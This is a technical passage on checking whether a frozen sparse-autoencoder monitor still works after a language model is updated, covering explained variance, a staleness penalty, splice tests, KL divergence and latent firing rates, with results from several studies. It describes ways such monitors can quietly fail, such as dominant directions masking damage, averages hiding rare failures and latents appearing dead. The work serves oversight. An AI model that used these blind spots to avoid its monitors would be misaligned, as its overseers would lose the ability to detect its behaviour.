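FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖².

Here x is a token's activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over all tokens in the canary set. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. It is 100% if the reconstruction is perfect, 0% if the SAE does no better than always predicting x̄, and negative if it does worse.

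An update can change the average activation, so the owner has to choose whether to use the old average or the new one. Suppose a canary set has two tokens with activations (9, 0) and (11, 0), which the SAE reconstructs exactly. The update adds 3 to the second coordinate, for which the SAE has no latent. The activations are now (9, 3) and (11, 3), but the reconstructions are still (9, 0) and (11, 0).

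| Calculation | Squared error | Variance (summed) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's average | 18 | 2 | −800% |
| Old model's average | 18 | 20 | 10% |
| New average, constant part of the error ignored | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The new model's average is the right baseline because it is the best constant guess for the new activations. Using the old average instead would add the shift to the variance as well as the error, so in this example the score would stay above zero no matter how far the activations moved.

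The last row follows the definition in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses the variance of the error and so misses any constant error. It is still useful to compare this score with the one in the first row, because a large gap means that much of the loss is a constant offset, which the owner can correct by adding one vector. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that how far fine-tuning moves the average activation depends on the training method.

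Software packages also differ in how they combine tokens. The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim points out that two common SAE libraries, SAELens and SAEBench, computed a separate ratio for each token and averaged the ratios, which gives more weight to tokens near the average. Suppose two tokens have squared errors of 10 and 0.5, and their squared distances from the average are 100 and 1. Dividing the sums gives an FVU of 10.5/101, or about 10%, while averaging the two ratios gives 30%. Forgetting to subtract the average also raised one of Heimersheim's results for the small model Pythia-70M from 72% to 80%. An owner who upgrades the evaluation software along with the model should therefore score the old model again with the new software.

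An update can also change the variance in FVU's denominator. If the variance doubles and the SAE's squared error stays the same, FVU halves even though the SAE is no more accurate, so the owner should record the squared error as well.

An SAE can explain well over 0% of the variance in activations and still do poorly. Heimersheim replaced each activation in two layers of Pythia-70M with the nearest of several thousand cluster centres, and this explained 72% to 87% of the variance. An SAE that uses dozens of latents per token should explain more.

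Real updates can push explained variance below zero. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a frozen SAE applied to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning CLIP for image classification lowered explained variance from 78% to −28%. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones raised it to 35%, and penalising changes to the activations during fine-tuning kept it at 77%. Even with the penalty, only 67% of the SAE features that the original model used were preserved, so nearly unchanged explained variance does not mean that the same features fire.

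### How much of the loss comes from the old dictionary?

Explained variance can fall because the old dictionary no longer fits or because the new activations are harder for any dictionary to rebuild. The staleness penalty from the first section measures only the first of these losses. Gupte and colleagues, in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, derive it for a linear autoencoder, which rebuilds every activation from the same k perpendicular directions:

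1. Subtract the average from the new activations and compute their covariance matrix Σ, which gives the variance along any direction.
2. Let P be the projection onto the autoencoder's k directions. Its average squared error is the variance it leaves out, tr[(I − P)Σ].
3. The error is smallest when the k directions are those with the most variance, the top k principal components. Call this projection P_new.
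4. Subtract this smallest error from that of the old projection P_old. The result is the staleness penalty, S = tr[(P_new − P_old)Σ].

The penalty is thus the variance that the best k directions capture and the old ones miss. It depends on the principal angles between the two sets of directions. These are 0° where the sets overlap and 90° where an old direction lies entirely outside the new set. If A is the sum of the squared sines of these angles, and λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal components from largest to smallest, then

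(λ_k − λ_{k+1}) A ≤ S ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d) A.

The penalty grows with the squared sine of the rotation, multiplied by a difference in variance. The lower limit uses the smallest difference in variance between a direction the best dictionary keeps and one it drops, and the upper limit uses the largest difference between any two directions.

With two coordinates and k = 1, the limits coincide and the penalty is S = (λ₁ − λ₂) sin²θ. Suppose the variances are 9 and 1, so the best direction explains 90% of the total. If the update turns the activations by 30°, the old direction captures 9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 7 and misses 3. The best direction would miss 1, so the penalty is 2, which matches (9 − 1) × 0.25. For a 10° turn, the penalty is only 0.24. With a third coordinate, the limits differ. For variances of 9, 2 and 1, the penalty for a 30° turn ranges from 1.75, if the old direction now tilts towards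 the direction with variance 2, to 2, if it tilts towards the one with variance 1.

A different update can produce the same score without making the dictionary stale:

| Update | Variances along the principal components | Explained by old direction | Explained by best direction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 and 1 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Turn by 30° | 9 and 1 | 70% | 90% | 2 |
| Add 5 to the variance in every direction | 14 and 6 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

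If explained variance falls from 90% to 70%, the monitor's owner needs a refit SAE to tell which of the last two rows applies. If it is the last row, replacing the old SAE would gain nothing.

The penalty can be zero even if the latents have changed meaning, since an update could swap two coordinates that the dictionary covers without harming the reconstruction. The formula also doesn't predict how much worse a real SAE's reconstruction will get, since a real SAE picks different latents for each token.

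### Five generations of synthetic text

Gupte and colleagues tested frozen SAEs on a sequence of updates that gradually damage a model. They had Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B each write about 5.1 million tokens of text, trained each model on its own text, and repeated this with the updated model for five generations. They scored the original SAE on each generation using the same real web text, so any change in score could not come from the inputs.

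Because any further training can change activations, they also trained a control from each starting model on fresh real text each generation, with the same number of tokens and training steps. On held-out text, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of Pythia's control rose from 23.2 to about 30. By the fifth generation, the model trained on synthetic text had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

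Suppose a frozen SAE explains 90% of the variance on the original model, 80% on the control and 65% on the model trained on synthetic text. The 10-point drop on the control comes from continued training, so synthetic text accounts for only 15 of the 25 points lost on the other model. The owner of the SAE still has to deal with all 25. Gupte and colleagues report only the gap between the control and the synthetic-text model, which would be 15 points here. A gap of zero in their results would mean that synthetic text did no extra harm, but the SAE could still have become stale on both models.

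For Pythia, they measured layer 8 of 12. The gap in explained variance grew over the generations for all three dictionary sizes and all three SAE designs they tried, and it was largest for the largest dictionary. For Gemma, they measured three of the 26 layers:

| Gemma-2-2B layer | Gap between synthetic text and control |
|---|---|
| 5 | Little change over the generations |
| 12 | Moderate |
| 19 | Large, and growing with each generation |

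Checking only layer 5 would have missed most of the damage. Adapting the SAE to each generation closed most of the gap in both models, so most of the gap was due to staleness.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Gupte and colleagues trained each sequence of models only once and used purely synthetic text, which is a harsher change than most real updates. Gemma's training also used a number format that can round small weight changes to zero, so comparing the two models' losses gives little evidence about which kind of model is more robust.

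### One direction can hide the rest

A few tokens with massive activations can place most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of many models. If w is this share, the total splits into two parts:

FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_rest.

Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the total FVU was close to (1 − w) × FVU_rest. Suppose PC1 holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99) and an update doubles FVU_rest from 20% to 40%. The explained variance falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%. If PC1 held half the variance, the same increase in FVU_rest would lower the explained variance from 90% to 80%.

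The table gives Delisle and Tan's results for SAEs that use 64 latents per token. No update was involved.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Explained variance, as usually reported | Unexplained share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
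| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The usual score puts Qwen's SAE first, but it leaves the largest share of the rest unexplained.

An update can leave PC1 largely unchanged, and the score then stays high. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations kept largely the same values and positions after instruction tuning in LLaMA2 and Mistral models, though in Mixtral-8x7B they disappeared from the newline token. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same maximum activation, 7,968, for Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after instruction tuning. Other updates change the outliers, as in the Qwen1.5 chat model from the previous section, and the score can then make the damage look worse than it is. In the 99% example, if the SAE misses 5% of the variance along PC1 and does no worse on the rest, the score falls from 99.8% to about 94.9%.

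For most monitors, the variance outside PC1 matters more than PC1 itself. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, emotion and news topic on the activations of eight models. Removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, while classifiers that used only PC1 did little better than guessing. PC1 does matter for the language model's own predictions. Replacing it with its average in Qwen2.5-7B raised the prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

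The masking effect varies with the layer, the prompt length and the tokens the owner includes. In Pythia-160M, PC1 held 93% of the variance at layer 4 and 45% at layer 10. If the SAE's error on the rest of the variance doubled from 20% to 40%, explained variance would fall by 1.3 points at layer 4 and 11 points at layer 10, so a larger fall in a later layer need not mean more damage there. For a published Pythia-160M SAE, explained variance was 97.6% on texts of 128 tokens and 88.1% on texts of 2,049 tokens, even though the SAE explained a slightly larger share of the variance outside PC1 in the longer texts.

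In the experiment with synthetic text, Gupte and colleagues left out special tokens such as the start-of-text token. According to Delisle and Tan, this lowers PC1's share from 77% to 15% in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but only from 92% to 88% in one of Pythia-160M. Gupte's Pythia results may therefore understate the damage outside PC1. Such masking is less likely to explain the differences between Gemma's layers.

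Removing PC1 isn't always enough. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, was trained without tokens that have extreme norms. When one of these SAEs was tested on all tokens, its explained variance was −2%, even though the model hadn't been updated. With PC1 removed, its error was 178 times the remaining variance, because its errors on the extreme tokens also lay outside that direction. Excluding those tokens, 0.8% of the total, raised explained variance to 76%, and removing PC1 then made almost no difference. The owner should therefore exclude such tokens before removing PC1.

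### What to report

The owner should compute PC1 separately for each model and remove it from both the activations and the reconstructions. The old model's PC1 can't be reused for the new model. If 99% of the new model's variance lies along its PC1 and the old PC1 is just 5° away, removing the old one leaves behind PC1 variance equal to three-quarters of the variance in all other directions combined. The owner should also report the error along PC1 separately, because the language model depends on that direction.

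Scores should be separate for each layer and type of text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. Their activations were similar at matching depths on web text but differed in later layers on instructions. A canary set of web text could miss such a change. An invented report, with PC1 removed throughout, might look like this:

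| Layer and text | Old SAE, old model | Old SAE, new model | Refit SAE, new model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, web text | 80% | 79% | 80% | Almost nothing lost |
| Late, web text | 78% | 74% | 78% | Slightly stale |
| Late, instructions | 76% | 55% | 75% | Stale |
| Late, code | 75% | 58% | 59% | Harder for any SAE of this kind to rebuild |

The gap between the last two scores in each row is a practical measure of the staleness penalty. For a fair comparison, the refit SAE needs the same dictionary size and about the same number of active latents per token (L0) as the old one. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, raising the number of latents per token from 32 to 128 cut the unexplained share outside PC1 from 18% to 11%. Random variation between training runs matters less. Its standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points for GPT-2 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, so it could not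 account for the 20-point gap on instructions in the table.

An SAE refit to the updated model may reconstruct its activations better than the old SAE does and still be a worse monitor. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than SAEs trained on base models, but were far worse at detecting machine-written text.

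A new SAE may lack the latent that the owner used to track. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, because each SAE had rebuilt the activations' first principal component (PC1) from a different set of latents. When they trained SAEs with PC1 removed and added it back afterwards, 73% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same method also cut the error on the remaining variance by a third.

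## Does the model still work when the old SAE's reconstruction is spliced in?

Explained variance gives every part of an activation equal weight, whether or not the language model uses it. The splice test measures whether the reconstruction keeps what the model uses. The owner replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers and measures how much worse the model predicts text. A bad result shows that the SAE has lost something that later layers rely on. It doesn't mean the model's output is worse in deployment, where the monitor reads the activations without changing them.

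### How to compute loss recovered

The test uses the loss that language models are trained on, cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. A loss of 1.70 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.70), or about 18%. The owner runs the same text through the updated model three times:

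1. With the model intact, to get the clean loss L_clean.
2. With every activation at the chosen layer set to zero, to get L_zero.
3. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations, to get L_SAE.

Loss recovered is the share of the gap between the first two losses that the reconstruction closes:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean).

The score is 100% if the splice does not worsen the model's predictions, 0% if the reconstruction works only as well as zeros, and negative if it works worse. *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, still reports this score next to explained variance.

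For example, when an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B was tested on the chat version, the chat model's loss was 1.70 clean, 10.37 with the layer zeroed and 1.80 with the reconstruction spliced in. Loss recovered is (10.37 − 1.80)/(10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57/8.67, or 98.85%. The raw increase in loss from splicing, L_SAE − L_clean, is 0.10 nats.

### Three base models and their chat versions

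The Mistral figures come from the 2024 experiment that applied base-model SAEs to chat models. The results below exclude outlier tokens, unlike the results from the same experiment in an earlier section.

For each of three model families, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, using middle-layer activations on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. They then tested each SAE on both models with 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text, without a chat template.

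| SAE from | Tested on | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.7% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B base | Base | 22 | 2.29 | 2.65 | 96.6% | 74.4% |
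| Qwen1.5-0.5B base | Chat | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | Chat | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 95.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | Base | 44 | 2.29 | 2.67 | 96.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2B (first version) base | Base | 39 | 2.11 | 2.56 | 95.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 2B base | Chat | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | 25.3% | −1,499% |
| Gemma 2B chat | Chat | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 99.4% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2B chat | Base | 6,928 | 2.11 | 98.30 | −832% | −266,213% |

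The old Mistral SAE is not stale by the splice test. Splicing it in degrades the chat model by 0.10 nats, compared with 0.12 for the base model and 0.08 for a refit SAE. On Qwen, the old SAE degrades the model less than the refit one does, by 0.24 nats against 0.43. This can happen because SAE training minimises reconstruction error, not the degradation from splicing. Small differences between rows mean little because there is only one SAE per model.

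On Gemma, the SAEs transfer poorly in both directions. On the chat model, the base SAE recovers only a quarter of the loss and activates more than five times as many latents per token as it did on the base model. Splicing the chat SAE into the base model raises the loss far above the 12.45 that results from zeroing the layer. The refit SAE recovers 99.4% of the loss on the chat model, so the chat model's activations are still easy to reconstruct and the problem is the old dictionary.

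The researchers attribute the failure to the size of the update, since the weights of Gemma's chat version differ from the base model's by an unusual amount compared with other fine-tuned models. This is a correlation across a few models, but an owner can still use the weight difference as a warning sign, and can measure it without running either model.

The course project from the section on norms, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, suggests that the failure did not come from one bad SAE. It used a different SAE for the same Gemma base model, at layer 6 instead of layer 9, and the loss added by the splice rose from 0.51 nats on the base model to 4.21 on the Python version.

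### Replies and user prompts

Chat models mostly process conversations rather than text like the Pile, so the researchers also tested the SAEs on conversations. They had the chat models answer about 50 instructions, then spliced in the reconstruction on either the reply alone or the user's prompt alone.

| Chat model and text | Clean loss | Splice cost, refit SAE | Splice cost, old SAE | Loss recovered, old SAE |
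|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, replies | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 97.4% |
| Qwen, replies | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 95.1% |
| Gemma, replies | 0.32 | 0.40 | 19.13 | −54% |
| Mistral, prompts | 3.25 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 99.95% |
| Qwen, prompts | 4.20 | 2.35 | −0.51 | 104% |
| Gemma, prompts | 6.43 | −0.03 | 39.97 | −182% |

On replies, the old Mistral and Qwen SAEs again do nearly as well as the refit ones, but both old and refit SAEs do poorly. The intact Mistral model typically gives its own next token a probability of about 85%, because it always chose the most likely token when writing the replies. The probability falls to 61% with the old SAE spliced in and to 63% with the refit SAE. Refitting on the same kind of text would therefore remove only 0.03 of the 0.33 nats that the old SAE adds to the loss. Both SAEs were trained on the Pile, so part of the added loss probably comes from the unfamiliar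 text.

On user prompts, some splices improve the model's predictions, which pushes loss recovered above 100%. Chat training teaches a model to write replies, not to predict what users will type, so the clean loss on prompts is high and leaves room for improvement. The old SAE may remove some of what chat training added, making the model predict prompts more like the base model. If so, a score of 104% indicates that the reconstruction has changed the model's computation. In the same Qwen row, the old SAE also looks far better than the refit one on loss recovered, although the old SAE explains less of the variance (55% against 67%). An owner should therefore judge loss recovered on replies and ordinary text, not on user prompts.

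### Why the splice test and explained variance disagree

The old SAE explains 8 percentage points less variance than the refit SAE on the Mistral chat model and 17 points less on the Qwen chat model. Yet its loss recovered is almost the same as the refit SAE's on Mistral and higher on Qwen. The course project found the same pattern on its mathematics version of Mistral-7B, where explained variance fell by 10 points but the loss added by splicing rose only from 0.15 to 0.16 nats.

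The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use all directions equally. In the toy example from the first section, the SAE failed to reconstruct the third coordinate after an update. Splicing in its reconstruction doesn't affect the model's performance if later layers ignore that coordinate, but harms it substantially if they depend heavily on it. A monitor that relies on information stored in the third coordinate has lost its signal in either case.

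Chat training could produce many errors of the harmless kind. In another 2024 test, SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B were spliced into the chat version on its own replies. They raised next-token loss only slightly more than refit SAEs did, but the gap between the two in explained variance was larger. The researchers speculated, without testing it, that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If they are right, and a monitor's target is one of the new features, the old SAE would miss it and the splice test would barely show the problem.

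The increase in loss also depends on where the SAE is spliced in. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. They report that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raise the model's loss more than SAEs on the output of an attention module or MLP, although both leave roughly the same share of variance unexplained. This is probably because a single module adds only a small part of the residual stream.

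A single direction can also account for much of the degradation from splicing. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with the first principal component (PC1) removed and added it back afterwards, the degradation in Qwen2.5-7B fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In eight other models, the reduction was at most 11%. If an update mainly disturbs PC1, the degradation can therefore rise sharply even though the part of the activation that most monitors read has hardly changed.

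Low explained variance doesn't prove that the latents have stopped working either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied an SAE for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the instruction-tuned version. The SAE explained only 50% of the variance at the last layer, but changing selected latents there flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 test cases. An earlier check gave a score of 82% because it used activations from four layers too early. A good score alone therefore doesn't show that the SAE is reading the right layer. An owner can catch such mistakes by first reproducing the SAE's known scores on the old model.

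### Why 98% may be a poor result

Loss recovered looks high partly because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of ln 32,000 = 10.37 nats, exactly the loss with the layer zeroed. Loss recovered is therefore 0% for uniform guessing and 100% for the intact model, and almost any useful reconstruction scores near 100%.

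On the Mistral chat model, each percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to 0.087 nats, so a score of 95.6% would mean that splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.38 nats. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* found a gap of the same size between Gemma-2-2B and its control after five generations of training on synthetic text. A score of 95.6% sounds like a pass, even though few owners would accept an update that damaged the model's predictions this much.

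The increase in loss from splicing, measured in nats, avoids this problem, and McDougall and colleagues use it as one of their two main measures of an SAE's accuracy. An owner can judge whether an increase is high by comparing it with the increases that SAEs cause on the models they were trained on. For Delisle and Tan's ordinary SAEs on nine models, the increase ranged from 0.08 nats for Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B. The old SAE's increase of 0.10 nats on the Mistral chat model is within this range, but the 6.99 nats on the Gemma chat model is about 29 times the top of the range. The same SAE's increase on the old model is a better reference, because the increase also depends on the layer, the dictionary and the number of active latents.

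The clean loss must come from the updated model, since the update changes how well the model predicts the test text. On the Pile, chat training raised Mistral's clean loss from 1.51 to 1.70. Subtracting the old model's clean loss from the spliced loss would give an increase of 0.29 nats, nearly three times the true increase. For Qwen, the same mistake would give 0.94 nats instead of 0.24. This mistake can also hide damage. If further training lowers the clean loss from 2.0 to 1.8 and the splice raises it back to 2.0, a comparison with the old model would show no increase, even though the splice added 0.2 nats.

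Averages also hide rare failures. Suppose the reconstruction becomes useless on one token in a thousand, such as the key word in a request for a dangerous recipe. If the loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, the model gives the right token less than a hundredth of its former probability. Yet the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats, and loss recovered on the Mistral chat model would fall by only 0.06 percentage points. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) similarly notes that latents can have an average score of 0.99 even if 5% of them behave wrongly, as long as the others compensate. The owner should therefore measure the increase in loss from splicing separately on the kind of text the monitor is meant to flag, and look at the worst tokens as well as the average.

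### Comparing whole predictions with KL divergence

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If p is the intact model's prediction and q is the prediction with the SAE spliced in, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The owner averages this over all positions in the text. It is zero only if the two predictions are identical, and it can't be negative.

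Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The intact model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next token is A, both models have the same loss, so the splice seems to have no effect. But the KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln 0.25 = 0.42 nats, because the two models give B and C different probabilities.

KL divergence also avoids the puzzle of scores above 100%. On Qwen's user prompts, the splice lowered the loss by 0.51 nats, so it must have changed the predictions. Any such change gives a positive KL divergence, even if the new predictions fit the text better. If the test text is sampled at random from the intact model's own predictions, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence, so the two measures agree on average. They can differ on web text, on user prompts and on replies for which the model always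 chose the most likely token.

As with the clean loss, p must come from the updated model. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with their base models and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 1.1 nats per token, ten times the effect of splicing the old SAE into the Mistral chat model. Comparing the spliced new model with the old model would therefore mostly measure the fine-tuning.

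KL divergence is an average, so it can hide rare failures too. *Breaking the Block* (2025), which trains SAEs for chat models, reports it separately for special tokens. Template tokens are a small share of most texts, so this split is sensible when an update changes the chat template.

### Do later tests confirm the early results?

Later tests mostly support the finding that an old SAE can still work after an update, but they also show that the result depends on the layer. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *DLM-Scope*. They studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs with identical settings on the base model and its instruction-tuned version, then spliced both sets into the instruction-tuned version at six depths.

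At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, splicing in the old SAE degraded the model by nearly the same amount as splicing in the refit one. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the old SAE degraded it clearly more, and the gap was large on the model's own replies. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model's dictionary lacks directions that the tuned model uses at this depth to follow instructions. The 2024 experiment on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma tested only middle layers, so it could not have found a failure this deep. The synthetic-text experiment on Gemma-2-2B also found the most damage in its deepest layer, but it measured explained variance, not the effect of splicing.

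In the early layers of Dream, a diffusion language model, splicing in an SAE with few active latents can lower the loss even when the model hasn't been updated. Wang and colleagues found this effect to be absent or much weaker in ordinary language models. For a diffusion model, a lower loss after splicing therefore doesn't indicate a problem by itself, and comparing the old SAE with a refit one is more informative.

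Pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero, gives a different pattern across layers. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* tested unchanged SAEs on pruned versions of four models, with measures that included loss and KL divergence. The results were worse at middle layers than at early or late ones. Removing the smallest weights did the most harm, while methods that also use the activations flowing through each weight did much less. A weight change moves the activations most when it acts on directions along which the layer's inputs are large, and pruning by weight size alone ignores this. Since the most fragile layer differs between kinds of update, the owner should run the splice test at the layer the monitor reads.

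In an earlier pruning experiment, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*) set half the weights in Gemma-2-2B's attention modules and MLPs to zero. They found that the old SAEs did about as well on the pruned model as SAEs trained on it. On the attention output at layer 12, the old SAE had a KL score of 0.852 and the new one 0.824, where 1 is perfect.

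The old SAE's KL divergence was only 0.006 nats, even though its score of 0.852 is much lower than the 98.9% loss recovered on the Mistral chat model. If the score uses a zeroed output as its zero point, as loss recovered does, then removing this attention output altogether would change the predictions by only about 0.04 nats. Results from different sites in a model are therefore comparable in nats but not as percentages.

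*Gemma Scope 2* includes SAEs for the base and chat versions of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It adds less evidence than its size suggests, because McDougall and colleagues relied on the 2024 finding instead of testing it again. They started each chat SAE from the matching base SAE and trained it further on the chat model's replies, and they report no splice results for the unchanged base SAEs on the chat models.

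All of these tests cover either pruning or fine-tuning a base model. None covers quantisation or replacing a chat model with its next release, which are the updates that the owner of a deployed monitor is most likely to face.

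## Do the SAE's latents still fire on the same things?

Explained variance, the splice test and the staleness penalty from *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* all measure an SAE's reconstruction as a whole, but a monitor that tracks a single latent depends on that latent still firing on the same things. The owner can check this by running the canary set through both models and encoding both sets of activations with the frozen SAE.

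### Five signals

| Signal | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of latents active per token |
| Share of dead latents | Latents that never fire on the test tokens |
| Share of dense latents | Latents that fire on a large share of tokens, usually over 10% |
| Firing rate | For each latent, the share of tokens on which it fires |
| Correlation on identical tokens | For each latent, how closely its new values follow its old ones, token by token |

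The first three describe the whole dictionary. L0 is the sum of all the firing rates, so it can stay the same when some latents fire more and others fire less. In a TopK SAE it stays at K almost regardless of the update. In other designs a large jump is a warning, as on the first Gemma 2B, where L0 rose from 39 to 219 and the splice test failed. A moderate rise is harder to interpret, since L0 rose by a third on the Mistral chat model, where the old SAE passed the splice test.

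The last signal compares a latent's old value x_t with its new value y_t at each token t:

c = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_t − x̄)² Σ(y_t − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For a rare latent that always fires at the same strength and keeps its firing rate, c is roughly the share of its old firings that recur on the same tokens.

Each signal misses something. The table follows one invented latent over six tokens, with an alarm that goes off at a value of 3.

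| Model | Values on the six tokens | Firing rate | Correlation with old values | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 33% | | Tokens 1 and 2 |
| Update A | 2.5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 1 | None |
| Update B | 0, 0, 5, 4, 0, 0 | 33% | −0.49 | Tokens 3 and 4 |
| Update C | 5, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.999 | Tokens 1 and 2 |

Update A stops the alarm from going off without changing the latent's firing rate or correlation. Update B makes the latent fire on the wrong tokens, and only the correlation shows this. Update C makes the latent dense, but the alarm still works. An owner who has set a threshold on a latent therefore also has to check its alarms, as with a probe.

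### Rare latents can look dead by chance

If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, independently of one another, the chance that it never fires in a sample of N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

A latent that fires on average once per 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens, which would make it look dead. A sample of 300,000 tokens lowers that chance to 5%. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, lowering the chance to 5% takes a sample of three million.

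Real text makes this worse, because firings come in clusters. Suppose a latent fires ten times in each document about a certain poison, and there is one such document per million tokens. The latent still fires on one token in 100,000 on average, but a sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no such document.

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found that latents counted as dead in some of its SAEs still fired, but far too rarely for its counting window to detect. An owner who compares the share of dead latents measured on billions of training tokens with the share measured on a small canary set will see a large increase even if the model hasn't changed.

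Running identical tokens through both models removes most of this problem, since an unchanged model would give identical counts. A latent that fired once on the old model can still go from live to dead by losing a single firing, so the owner should set a minimum, such as ten firings on the old model. Random text is an inefficient test for a latent that matters to the monitor. It's better to store passages on which the latent fired and passages on which it almost fired. If the owner stored only passages on which it fired, small random changes could remove firings but hardly add any, so the latent would seem to be firing less overall.

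### Why a rise in dense latents is ambiguous

An SAE is supposed to describe each token with a few specific features, but it also needs dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, to represent information that is present on that many tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. They took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the activations every direction that its dense latents span, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

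Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions along one line. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence or the text. Others, in the last layer, raise the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. About 40% of the dense latents in that layer lie partly along directions that hardly affect which token the model predicts, and some of these control how confident the prediction is. The number of dense latents is stable through the middle layers and rises in the last two.

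After an update, the number of dense latents may rise because the new model carries more of this kind of information, which is harmless to most monitors, or because ordinary latents have started to fire on many more tokens. Suppose a latent fires when its input is above 0, and its input follows a bell curve with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. The latent fires on 0.13% of tokens. If the update raises the mean to −1, the latent fires on 16% of tokens and counts as dense.

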